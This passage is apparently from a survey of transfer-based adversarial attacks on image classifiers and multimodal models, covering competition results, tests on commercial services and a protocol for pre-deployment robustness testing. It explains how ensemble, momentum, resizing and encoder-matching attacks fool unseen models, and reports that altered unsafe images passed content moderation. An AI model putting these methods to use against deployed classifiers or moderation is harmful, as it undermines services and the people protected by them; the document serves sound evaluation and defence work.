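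The two sides' theoretical positions are closer than their dispute suggests. Zheng and colleagues defend flatness, but their bound includes a separate term for the difference between the models. Long and colleagues take Fan and colleagues' result to show that flatness is one of several contributors to transfer. The results so far fit that reading. Flatness makes an image less dependent on the exact shape of one surrogate's loss, and it helps most when the target's loss has a similar shape.

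### Which observations the theories cover

The theories explain why adding surrogates helps, and why it helps less when the new ones closely resemble the old. They also explain why near-perfect success on the surrogates is poor evidence of transfer. For a population of similarly trained networks with the same architecture, they explain why methods such as MBA can do well by sampling variants of a single network.

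These theories mostly do not cover the asymmetry between pairs of models. Yao and colleagues average over all possible models, so the error they study does not describe transfer from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152 or the reverse. In Fan and colleagues' bound, the difference between two models on the original image is the same in both directions, so the limits can differ only because of the surrogate's gradient and curvature. That might help explain why GoogLeNet was a poor surrogate, but not why it was an easy target.

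The average loss across targets can also be high when an attack fails completely on one architecture, because a few badly fooled models can raise the average a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that ensemble attacks did consistently well on convolutional networks but varied more on transformers.

The theories also don't predict how hard targeted attacks are. Their definitions barely change when the attacker picks which wrong label the model should give, yet the basic targeted attack in the 2026 benchmark almost never worked on transformers, despite near-perfect success on most of its surrogates. A discrepancy term allows for such a gap, but the term's size can't be known without testing the image on the target.

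## Blind tests in competitions and on commercial services

In laboratory tests, researchers have the target models, so they can adjust an attack until it works on them, sometimes without meaning to. SVRE and AdaEA, for example, use settings that were chosen based on their success against the target models. In a blind test, the attacker has to finish the images, or the program that makes them, without trying them on the target. The target's design and training data may also be unknown, and it may have its own list of labels.

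### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Kurakin and colleagues, who include the organisers, report that they collected new photographs in ImageNet's categories, released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

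For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255 at random and clipped any changes that exceeded it. An attack had 500 seconds per batch. It earned a point for each image that succeeded against a defence. The published totals imply that 105 defences counted, so each attack faced 525,000 combinations of image and defence. These are the leading untargeted attacks and the best baseline:

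| Place | Team | Average success | Success on the most resistant defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia Huang | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | Baseline (one step) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

TSAIL, the team of Dong and colleagues, attacked an ensemble of eight models in ten steps with momentum. Huang, the runner-up, also attacked an ensemble in repeated steps, but randomly distorted the image before computing gradients. TSAIL's average score was only half a point higher, so a slightly different set of defences could have reversed the order. Huang's attack scored two and a half times as high as TSAIL's on the hardest defence, so it was probably more dangerous to a well-defended classifier.

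The fourth-placed team attacked without iterating, using an adversarial transformation network that turns an ordinary photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. The team had trained the network against eight classifiers. The attack took a median of 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for TSAIL, and finished 1.3 points behind.

The 44-point gap between TSAIL and the baseline cannot be credited to iteration alone. The leading attacks differed from the baseline in number of steps, number of models and use of momentum or random distortion, and the contest did not test these differences separately.

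### How blind the contest was

Entrants could not see the defences, but they could guess which networks the defences used. ImageNet classifiers take a lot of computation to train, so many defenders started from the same few public networks. The second-placed defence, for instance, put random resizing and padding in front of the publicly released robust Inception-ResNet V2, which was one of TSAIL's eight surrogates. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) say in *CAAD 2018: Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* that TSAIL chose its models mainly by how likely defenders were to use them.

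TSAIL won the targeted track with 40.2%, and the next four entries scored between 34.8% and 36.9%. These rates are well above the near-zero targeted transfer found in many laboratory tests. Much of the 40.2% was probably white-box success on networks that the defenders had reused. TSAIL saw no targeted transfer in its own trials, so it attacked commonly used models as strongly as possible. At the smallest budget, it used only two models and 40 steps. Every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

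The best targeted baseline, a plain 20-step attack, still reached 20.0%. According to Sharma and colleagues, the organisers' example attacks used Inception V3. If the baseline did too, its score suggests that the network was common among the defences.

The organisers also ran three development rounds on the 1,000 public images before the final, and entrants could use their scores against other teams' submissions to adjust their programs. The contest prevented tuning to individual defences better than a laboratory study does, but entrants could still tune their programs to the field as a whole.

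### What the scoring rule rewards

TSAIL also won the defence track. Its classifier, which removed suspected adversarial noise before labelling, correctly labelled 95.3% of attacked images on average. This is consistent with attacks succeeding 78% of the time, because each attack's average included weak defences and each defence's average included weak attacks. Against the attack that worked best on it, TSAIL's defence correctly labelled only 11.8% of images. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th.

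The 2018 contest changed the scoring rule so that a defence got credit for an image only if it correctly labelled every attacker's version. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), which describes the winning entry, reports 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attacks. It also reports that the 2017 winner, which had averaged 95.3%, got 0.04% under the new rule when tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs against the five best attacks from 2017. The images and some of the conditions differed, but a drop that large comes mostly from requiring a defence to label every attacker's version correctly.

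### CAAD 2018

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) ran from May 2018 as part of GeekPwn, a hacking contest held in Shanghai. It kept the three tracks but doubled the largest allowed perturbation, to 32 steps out of 255. It cut the time limit from five seconds per image to one (1,000 seconds for 1,000 images), on a faster processor. The larger perturbation made transfer easier, while the shorter time limit hurt attacks that need many gradients.

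Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks. They first submitted TSAIL's 2017 untargeted attack to a development round, using all eight models but seven steps instead of ten, and it came seventh. They then switched to a trained generator like the one that came fourth in 2017. On the 1,000 development images, the generator fooled the two best 2017 defences at least 99.9% of the time, compared with about 70% for the momentum attack. The time limit hardly affected the generator because its optimisation took place during training.

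The second-placed untargeted entry was also a generator. *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (2018) describes training it on ten classifiers. Using several surrogates still helped, but under this time limit neither of the top two attacks computed its images iteratively. An attacker with no deadline would not face the same trade-off.

Sharma and colleagues had no trained generator for targeted attacks, so they tried to improve the momentum attack. They measured success on NASNet, a classifier outside their ensemble, and on the winning 2017 defence, which removed noise from each image before passing it to classifiers that included two of their surrogates.

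| Targeted attack | Steps | NASNet | Winning 2017 defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0% |
| With random resizing | 10 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| With random resizing | 1,000 | 71.5% | 68.9% |
| With blurred gradients | 10 | 29.6% | 62.9% |
| With both | 10 | 45.9% | 62.0% |

Increasing the number of steps a hundredfold raised the plain momentum attack's success rate by less than half a percentage point. With random resizing, the same increase raised the rate from under 1% to over 70%. The contest allowed only about ten steps, so Sharma and colleagues combined resizing with blurring. They won, but could not explain why blurring worked so well. In later laboratory tests, blurring lowered transfer to transformers, but the classifiers in this contest were mostly convolutional.

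### Fifth place for the iterative ensemble attack

Liu, Zhang and Yu's attack uses plain iteration with loss fusion and adds a switch for models that are already fooled. It came fifth in the targeted track under the team name RNG. GeekPwn (2018) confirms the placing and says that nearly a hundred teams took part in the online competition. Because the announcement gives ranks without scores and the paper has no table of success rates on unseen models, the placing is nearly all the evidence for how well the attack transfers.

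Fifth place is hard to interpret because the attack could have nearly matched the winner or been far behind, and GeekPwn does not report how many of the teams entered the targeted track. The very similar FatFingers entry had come third in 2017 with 36.8%, so the approach was already competitive under similar rules.

The paper describes neither random resizing nor blurring. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, an ensemble attack without these techniques almost never reached the target class on a classifier outside the ensemble. RNG therefore probably earned many of its points on defences built from its six surrogates or close relatives of them. The same tests also cast doubt on Liu, Zhang and Yu's claim that extra steps would easily strengthen the attack, at least against unfamiliar classifiers.

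GeekPwn also held a live contest on stage. One team altered a picture of the host, Jiang Changjian, and Amazon's celebrity recognition service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. This shows that such an error was possible on a commercial service, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### The 2016 test on Clarifai

A commercial service's model may not resemble the public networks used to make an attack, and the attacker does not know whether it does. In 2016, Liu and colleagues tested their ensemble images on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They did not query the service to build a surrogate model.

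They first submitted their 100 original photographs and judged all the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images in four sets of 100, which were targeted and untargeted images computed either on VGG-16 alone or on several networks together. Most of the untargeted images from both sources misled the service, though the paper gives no exact rate. For the targeted images it does:

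| Targeted images computed on | Labels unrelated to the original | Labels close to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

Some of the labels were close to the target class. For a picture of rose hips with the target class "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For a picture of a viaduct with the target class "window screen", it returned "window" and "wall". General damage to the image does not easily explain such labels, so the rise from 2% to 18% is good evidence that using several surrogates helped against a truly unknown classifier.

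The reason for the rise from 57% to 76% is less clear. The ensemble images were also more distorted than those from VGG-16, which may have caused some of the extra errors. Liu and colleagues compared their attacks with random noise on their own networks but report no such comparison on Clarifai.

ResNet-152, which Liu and colleagues had left out of the ensemble, assigned the same images to the target class 38% of the time. On Clarifai the attack succeeded 18% of the time, even though a label only had to be close to the target to count. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues judged closeness themselves and may have been too generous or too harsh. With 100 images in each set, the 18% also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

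### Four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on the image services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings, and sent 36,000 adversarial images for each of two tasks. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. Every attack used a single surrogate, so the study provides no direct evidence about ensembles.

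Mao and colleagues had to decide what counted as a mistake, because a service may label a photograph of a baseball "sport" and usually returns several labels with different confidence scores. They read the responses to the original photographs and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on Google and AWS and below 10% on Alibaba and Baidu, where scores tend to be lower. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained. A different list or threshold would change the success rates, and the researchers discourage readers from using them to rank the services.

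The table gives the average error rate over the settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column covers random patterns that moved every colour value up or down by a tenth of the scale, about 26 steps out of 255. The researchers drew new patterns until one misled the surrogate, up to a limit of 1,000 attempts.

| Service | Average of gradient-based attacks | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
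| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

The random patterns did better on all four services without using a gradient. This doesn't show that gradients are useless, since several of the attacks in the average search for the smallest change that works and so alter the image much less. But an error on a service is weak evidence that an attack exploited something the service shares with the surrogate, because a large enough disturbance can make a classifier lose the right label even if they share nothing. Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between error rates and the overall size of the change (its ℓ2 norm), and a much weaker one with the largest change to any single value. That supports Dong and colleagues' suggestion that larger total changes transfer better.

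Mao and colleagues found that a single gradient step caused about 7 percentage points more errors than the iterated version of the same attack, which agrees with laboratory results for plain iteration. They did not test iteration with momentum, the kind that transfers best in the laboratory.

An attacker who sends no test images would also have had no way to know in advance which surrogate would work best. Networks pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, but attacks computed on them caused slightly fewer errors in object recognition. Attacks computed on VGG-16 produced error rates about 8 points higher than those computed on shallower or deeper VGG networks, while depth made no difference among the ResNets.

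The services also returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of the images. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that targeted attacks transfer in practice, although Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that targeted attacks made with a single surrogate almost never do. Mao and colleagues' test was easier because they counted whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, from only ten classes, whereas Liu and colleagues chose a distant target class beforehand.

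The study is also smaller than it looks, because all 36,000 images sent for each task come from the same 200 photographs, 20 per class in the object task. That is plenty for comparing attacks on the same pictures, but it is a small sample of what people upload. Companies can also replace the model behind a service without announcing it, so sending the same files again may test a different classifier.

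### From classifiers to multimodal models

Many commercial systems now accept an image with a written question and reply in text. These multimodal models have no fixed list of classes, so the attacker cannot raise the score of a target class. The usual surrogates are CLIP encoders, public networks trained to match pictures with captions from the web. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that reflects its content. The attacker alters one picture until several encoders give it numbers close to those of a second picture, hoping the commercial model will describe the second picture instead.

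The scaling study by Liu and colleagues found that attack success on classifiers rises steadily with each doubling of the number of surrogates. It also extended the method to twelve CLIP encoders. The target models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The figures below are averages over five target objects (cat, car, ship, deer and bird).

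| Commercial model | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

Liu and colleagues summarise the result for GPT-4o as more than 90%. That holds for cats, ships and birds at the larger budget, but deer reached 89% and cars only 52%. The choice of target object affected the result more than which commercial model was attacked.

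A GPT model scored each attack by checking whether the commercial model's description mentioned the target object. A description that mentions both the original object and the target, such as a cat, therefore counts as a success. Some successes could be accurate reports of a faint shape in the picture, since Liu and colleagues observe that the added pattern looks more like the target as the ensemble grows. A stricter rule also rejected images that the GPT model rated as badly distorted. Under that rule, the attack still succeeded more than 30% of the time for most targets at 8/255, a substantial rate for an unseen commercial system.

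### Two results from 2026

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success on newer systems with only three CLIP encoders. Its attack averaged 77.1% success on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1, without querying them while computing the images. Two earlier attacks using the same three encoders averaged 36.2% and 44.0%, so the encoders alone do not explain the result.

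The earlier attacks compared images using only the final layer of each encoder. Nie and colleagues also use several layers before it, where pictures and captions already correspond well. They randomly switch off parts of the surrogates during the attack, and penalise an image that works much better on one surrogate than on another. Like the fusion rules for classifiers, this penalty is meant to stop one model from dominating the result.

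The best of the six earlier methods in the study reached about 65%, 11.6 points behind this attack, which is a smaller gap than the comparison with those two attacks suggests. Attacks therefore already transferred often to recent commercial models before this one. Nie and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer did not reliably defend it and sometimes made the errors worse, and that altered versions of unsafe images could pass content moderation.

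Another study from 2026 found weak transfer. Qian (2026), in *JECA²*, attacked models that examine a photograph for signs of tampering and explain their verdict. The attack tries to make a model call a tampered picture real. With full access to SIDA, a publicly documented model for this task, it succeeded 87.2% of the time when it could alter the model's internal representation of the prompt as well as the image, and 80.3% with changes to the image alone. Qian then tested closed general-purpose models, counting only pictures that each model had recognised as fake before the attack:

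| Closed model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 18.2% |
| GPT-4V | 14.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11.9% |
| Random noise (average over the three) | 2.7% |

This comparison is well controlled because it includes a noise test and excludes earlier mistakes. It is also much larger than the Clarifai test, with more than 2,200 pictures per model. The attack clearly transferred, but not often, and Qian does not present it as a strong practical threat to closed services. The targets were old by 2026, and their names refer to model families whose versions change, so the rates do not apply to current systems.

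Qian also reports that adding a second surrogate raised the attack's success rate on FakeShield, another tampering detector, from 38.5% to 45.2%. However, the two surrogates were SIDA and FakeShield itself. The attack therefore had direct access to the model it was tested on, so the increase is not evidence that ensembles improve transfer.

The two studies from 2026 are consistent because they tested different kinds of attack. Nie and colleagues used general encoders and designed their attack to work across many models. Qian tuned an attack to one specialised detector, with a budget of 8/255, to hide evidence of tampering rather than suggest a new scene. Nie and colleagues' results show that a better-designed attack can transfer to closed services that would look fairly safe judging by Qian's result alone.

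## Testing a classifier before deployment

The attackers in the blind tests had to guess what they were attacking, but a developer testing a classifier before release has its parameters, its training data and any filter in front of it. The developer can therefore run a transfer attack on it with fairly little compute. The developer also chooses the surrogates, the budget and the images, and a poor choice of any of these can make the classifier look more or less robust than it is.

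### Describing the attacker

The developer should describe the attacker in writing before running any attack, because the description determines what counts as success. Suppose a website uses a classifier to block photographs of weapons. An attacker gains nothing if the classifier mistakes a rifle for a pistol, since the site blocks both, but succeeds if it assigns any label the site allows. The untargeted success rate overstates this risk because it includes mistakes between blocked categories, and the targeted rate understates it because it counts only one chosen label. The developer should count the attacked weapon images that receive any label the site allows.

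The description should also state which networks and data the attacker could obtain, whether they control exact pixel values, and how many images they can submit. It should cover the whole system, including any resizing or compression before the classifier. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on robust models, cites work in which preprocessing made query-based attacks about seven times less effective if they ignored it, but attacks that accounted for it easily overcame it. Testing the classifier alone therefore doesn't test the deployed system, and using attacks that ignore the preprocessing makes the system look more robust than it is.

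### Choosing the surrogates

TransferBench found that success depends mostly on how closely the surrogates resemble the target, so the test needs some surrogates that are very similar to it. The developer can make a more similar one than most attackers could by training the same architecture on the same data from a different random initialization. If the developer built the classifier by fine-tuning a public network, the ensemble should also include that network, because an attacker can download it. The ensemble must not include the target itself, or the test will measure white-box success instead of transfer.

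The result of a transfer test can depend heavily on how similar the source model is to the model being tested. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes attacks on a system that answers questions about pictures, with a budget of 4/255 and only the image encoder swapped. With full access to a robust encoder called SimCLIP, the attack made the system answer wrongly in 12.8% of cases. Images computed on FARE, another robust encoder, succeeded in 11.6% of cases, while images computed on the ordinary CLIP encoder never succeeded. A developer who had tested SimCLIP only with images from the ordinary encoder would have found none of these failures.

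The test also needs surrogates unlike the target, because an attacker who doesn't know the target's design will probably use a mixture. That mixture should include both ordinary and robust networks, since a developer cannot assume that either kind is always the harder test. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised the attack's success rate against robust targets by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but lowered it by 35.2 points against an ordinary ResNet-50. Awad's team had found that robust surrogates worked better against ordinary targets too, but they used a budget four times as large and surrogates that were only mildly robust.

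### Budgets, steps and image files

A single budget gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. Testing at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 shows whether the classifier fails under small changes or only under changes that a viewer might notice. The developer should fix these budgets, the step size and the number of steps in advance.

Ten steps are a reasonable start for an untargeted momentum attack, but targeted attacks often need hundreds. The developer can plot success on the target against the number of steps to see whether it has levelled off, which an attacker without queries cannot do. The highest success rate on that curve is a cautious estimate of the risk because it assumes the attacker uses the best number of steps. The result at the fixed number of steps is closer to what an attacker without queries would achieve, and a report should give both. Extra steps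 may change little when the surrogates are a poor match for the target. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, five times as many steps raised success on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by no more than about 3 points for any of nine transfer attacks.

Testers should save the attacked images as ordinary image files and reload them before the test. A step of 1.6 leaves many colour values between whole numbers, and saving rounds them. Wang and colleagues criticise studies that skip the saving, because attackers usually have to submit a saved image. They also recommend the updated public versions of ResNet, which had stronger training and resist attacks better than older versions with the same name.

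### Removing ordinary mistakes

Classifiers make mistakes without any attack, and an untargeted success rate that includes these mistakes can be misleading. *NatADiff* (2025), a paper on attacks that use an image generator, reports error rates for unaltered images in the same table as its attacks. A plain iterated attack made using a ResNet-50 had a 10.5% success rate against ViT-H, a large vision transformer that mislabelled 10.9% of the images before the attack. Across the eight unseen networks in the table, the attack raised the average error only from 5.7% to 7.3%.

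The problem is much larger for robust models, which often make more mistakes on clean images. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every wrong label as a successful attack, including mistakes the model would make without one. Its adversarially trained model therefore appears to fail often, but the choice of attack makes little difference. Success rates ranged only from 39.7% to 43.4% across the basic iterated attacks, whether they used one surrogate or four.

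Most of this is probably the model's ordinary error on clean images. For the model, Wang and colleagues cite *Fast is better than free* (2020), which introduced a fast form of adversarial training. The version trained against changes of 2/255 mislabelled 39.1% of clean ImageNet photographs, and the version trained against 4/255 mislabelled about 44.6%, which is more than the four-surrogate attack scored. The benchmark's weakest attack on this model scored 38.4%, and attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes, so its error on clean images is unlikely to be much higher than that.

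If c is the error rate on clean images and s the success rate under attack, and every image that was wrong before the attack stays wrong, then the share of correctly labelled images that the attack spoils is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

With c = 39.1%, the results for the adversarially trained model change considerably:

| Attack | Reported success | Estimated success on correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|
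| Plain iteration, one surrogate | 39.7% | 1% |
| Momentum, one surrogate | 40.6% | 2% |
| Momentum, four surrogates | 43.4% | 7% |
| OPS, one surrogate | 60.9% | 36% |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | 70.8% | 52% |

The estimates are rough, because the benchmark's 1,000 images may be easier or harder than ImageNet as a whole. The figure for four surrogates would be about 10% if the clean error were two percentage points lower, and about 4% if it were two points higher. The basic ensemble attack seemed to fool the model about 40% of the time, but after the correction it causes errors on perhaps 7% of the images the model would otherwise label correctly. The two strongest attacks remain a serious problem even after the correction.

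A developer can avoid this arithmetic by keeping only images that the target labels correctly before the attack. To compare several classifiers, the developer should keep only images that all of them label correctly, so that every success rate refers to the same images. But these images tend to be easy and probably resist attack better than average, so the resulting rates may understate the risk. A report should therefore also state each classifier's accuracy on the unfiltered images.

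### Simple baselines and complete results

Two baselines are the unaltered images and the same images with random noise as large as the attack's changes. In Mao and colleagues' test of four cloud services, random patterns caused more errors than the average gradient-based attack. If noise causes as many errors as the ensemble attack, the attack's errors are weak evidence that the target shares a flaw with the surrogates.

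The next baselines are a single gradient step, plain iteration, momentum on the best single surrogate, and momentum on the whole ensemble with equal weights. Comparing them shows how much the steps and the extra surrogates contribute. Stronger methods that transform the image before computing each gradient, such as OPS, are worth adding only after these baselines. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse in their benchmark than variance tuning, an older method. Variance tuning averaged 52.7%, while one of the newer attacks averaged 36.3%. The researchers blame unfair comparisons, including those between attacks that transform the image and attacks that do not. They also ask others to report how much computation their attacks use, since many recent attacks get their advantage from computing extra gradients.

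General benchmarks have had gaps too. Djilani and colleagues note that BlackboxBench covers 59 attacks, including some on adversarially trained models, but object that it left out the strongest recent defences. They also criticise research on black-box attacks for using large budgets, small networks and targets without defences. An attack's high rank in such a benchmark is a reason to include it in the test, but its published success rate does not predict how well it will work against a particular classifier.

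A test report should list untargeted and targeted results separately for each target classifier. A company may release a full classifier on its servers and a compressed one on phones, and an average could hide a weakness in either. The report should also give the attack's success rate on the surrogates, the networks used to compute the attack. If a targeted attack fails on the surrogates, its failure on the target is not evidence that the target is resistant.

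It is also useful to record which images each attack succeeds on. The developer can then count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, much as the 2018 competition did when scoring defences. Two attacks that each succeed on 5% of images may together succeed on anywhere from 5% to 10%. These records also make comparisons between attacks more precise. Suppose two ensembles are tested on the same 1,000 images and each succeeds on about half. If the first succeeds on 30 images where the second fails, and the second succeeds on 10 where the first fails, their success rates differ by 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. With separate sets of images, the margin would be about 4.4 points, and the developer could not tell which ensemble was stronger.

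### What a failed attack rules out

A successful attack proves that the classifier has a weakness, because it produces an image within the allowed perturbation that the classifier mislabels. If the attack fails, the classifier may still be vulnerable, since an attack with different surrogates or settings might succeed on the same image.

The sample of images limits the conclusion further. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails on all of n independently chosen images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

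(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack succeeds on none of 1,000 images, the upper limit on its success rate is about 0.3%. The limit is about 0.6% with 500 images and 3% with 100. To show that an attack succeeds less than once in 10,000 images, the developer would need about 30,000 images without a success.

A few successes raise the upper limit quickly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports two successes in 500 attempts to attack a robust ResNet-50 with images from an ordinary one. The measured rate is 0.4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.3%.

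Even 0.3% may be too high for some uses. At that rate, an attacker who submitted 1,000 different images would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that the test images are a random sample of those the attacker will use. But an attacker can choose photographs close to a boundary between labels, and a classifier for medical scans will receive images quite unlike ImageNet's. Running ten attacks on the same 1,000 images still gives a sample of 1,000 images, not 10,000.

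Testing on more images does not make up for a poor attack. The 0.3% limit applies only to one attack on one kind of image, and an attack that returned the photographs unchanged would give a limit just as low.

### Why the developer should also attack directly

Djilani and colleagues measured how much a transfer test can miss. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and counted the images whose predicted label changed. The surrogates were trained in the ordinary way.

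| Attack on the robust ResNet-50 | Success |
|---|---|
| Best of the pure transfer attacks (LGV) | 2.9% |
| BASES, ten surrogates with weights adjusted by queries | 2.8% |
| Square, many queries and no surrogate | 16.1% |
| AutoAttack, full access | 43.8% |

AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for measuring robustness, succeeded fifteen times as often as the best transfer attack. LGV had fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images, so the attack was capable but its surrogate was unsuitable. Adding more ordinary surrogates did not solve the problem, since BASES used ten of them along with feedback from the target.

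The developer has the parameters and so has no good reason to skip the white-box test. NIST defends such tests as a way to measure the worst case, which matters more if an employee might leak the weights or the company might later publish them. The white-box result also indicates how far the attack's success rate could rise if an attacker found a better surrogate than any in the developer's collection.

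*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. For images made with a robust vision transformer and tested on a robust ResNet-50, the ratio is 7.4% / 32.2% = 23%. A low ratio means the transfer attack missed most of the weaknesses that a direct attack found. If the transfer rate is low but the ratio is high, the target is hard to fool.

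The white-box attack has to be strong. *Fast is better than free* describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step adversarial examples that always started from the original photograph. The network labelled 85.2% of clean images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under a 50-step white-box attack with ten random restarts. Starting each training example from a random point within the perturbation budget raised accuracy under attack to 44%, with almost no change on clean images. A developer could not have told the two networks apart by their clean accuracy, and a one-step attack is a poor check because the failed network had been trained against that kind of attack.

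If the developer has added a defence, the attack must also be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of that defence. If the defence is a filter in front of the classifier, the tester should compute gradients through the filter or a close imitation of it. If the defence adds random noise, the tester should average the gradient over several random draws, so that each step works for most of them.

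A model that ranks high against white-box attacks can still be vulnerable to transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking based largely on AutoAttack. AutoAttack succeeded least often on one that combined a robust network with an ordinary one. Yet several transfer attacks worked better on that model than on models with plain adversarial training, which rank far lower. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogates. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they could check it by attacking the robust network alone.

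### Defences that hide their gradients

A defence can stop a gradient-based attack without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A value of 118 becomes 112, and still does after a tiny change, so the filter's slope is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is also zero almost everywhere. The iterated attack changes each value according to the sign of this gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it leaves the photograph unchanged and the developer records a success rate of 0%.

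A filter that rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 hides the classifier's gradient but leaves the classifier vulnerable. Raising a value from 118 to 122 changes the filter's output from 112 to 128, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 16. An attacker can use a surrogate without the filter to work out which pixel changes are likely to fool the classifier, then submit the altered image. A transfer attack can therefore reveal that a defence only hides the gradient.

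Awad and colleagues say early defences of this kind gave a false sense of security because adaptive attacks could get round them. Adversarial training can also hide gradients if it uses very small changes. Djilani and colleagues report that Papernot's team found this in early experiments with a substitute model. When Papernot's team doubled the perturbation budget, their transferred images got past the defence, but training against larger changes gave real protection.

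JPEG compression is a realistic example, because it rounds the image's frequency components and so provides no useful gradient. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, strong JPEG compression in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 looked like a fair defence at 4/255, because an attack computed on the classifier alone succeeded only 19.4% of the time. The researchers then replaced the compression with DDIM, a purifier that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. They used only three denoising steps so that they could compute gradients through the whole process. The resulting attack images succeeded against the JPEG-protected classifier 82.2% of the time, although the attack never used JPEG.

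Anyone with full access to a classifier can also run a transfer attack on it, so the best white-box attack can never do worse than the best transfer attack. If the measured white-box rate is lower, the white-box test has failed. The cause may be a hidden gradient or an unsuitable attack. In the same study, an attack called P2FA, which targets a network's internal features, succeeded on only 2.0% of images against the robust ResNet-50 despite full access, while plain iterated images from a robust transformer succeeded on 7.4%. P2FA was unsuitable here, since plain iteration with full access reached 32.2%, which shows that the ResNet-50 had a usable gradient.

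A transfer rate above the white-box rate suggests a problem with the classifier's gradients. A lower transfer rate is normal, but it does not prove that the gradients are sound, because both attacks may be weak.

### How the protocol changes the verdict

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests the same attacks under several protocols. It argues that the usual one, an untargeted attack at 16/255, overstates transfer because large changes can damage an image enough to confuse almost any classifier. Its main protocol reduces the budget to 4/255. Another keeps 16/255 but requires the classifier to output a chosen wrong label, which general damage is unlikely to cause.

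The table shows average success on three ordinary networks (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) for images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50. The last column gives the targeted attack's success on the ResNet-50 itself.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Maximin Expected Flatness | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
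| AWT (adjusts the surrogate's weights) | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA (attacks internal features) | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

On the same networks, the best attack success rate falls from 71.9% to 14.3% with the smaller budget, to 11.7% when the attack must produce a chosen label, and to 0.3% with both restrictions. A developer could therefore describe these networks as badly exposed or nearly safe, depending on the test protocol they choose.

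The drop does not prove that most of the 71.9% came from general damage, because a smaller budget also weakens attacks that exploit a real shared flaw. Plain iteration had the same budget of 16/255 and succeeded only 6.2% of the time, so the allowed size of the changes alone cannot explain the success of OPS. Separating general damage from the effect of a shared flaw would require adding noise or unrelated adversarial patterns of the same strength and measuring how many errors they cause.

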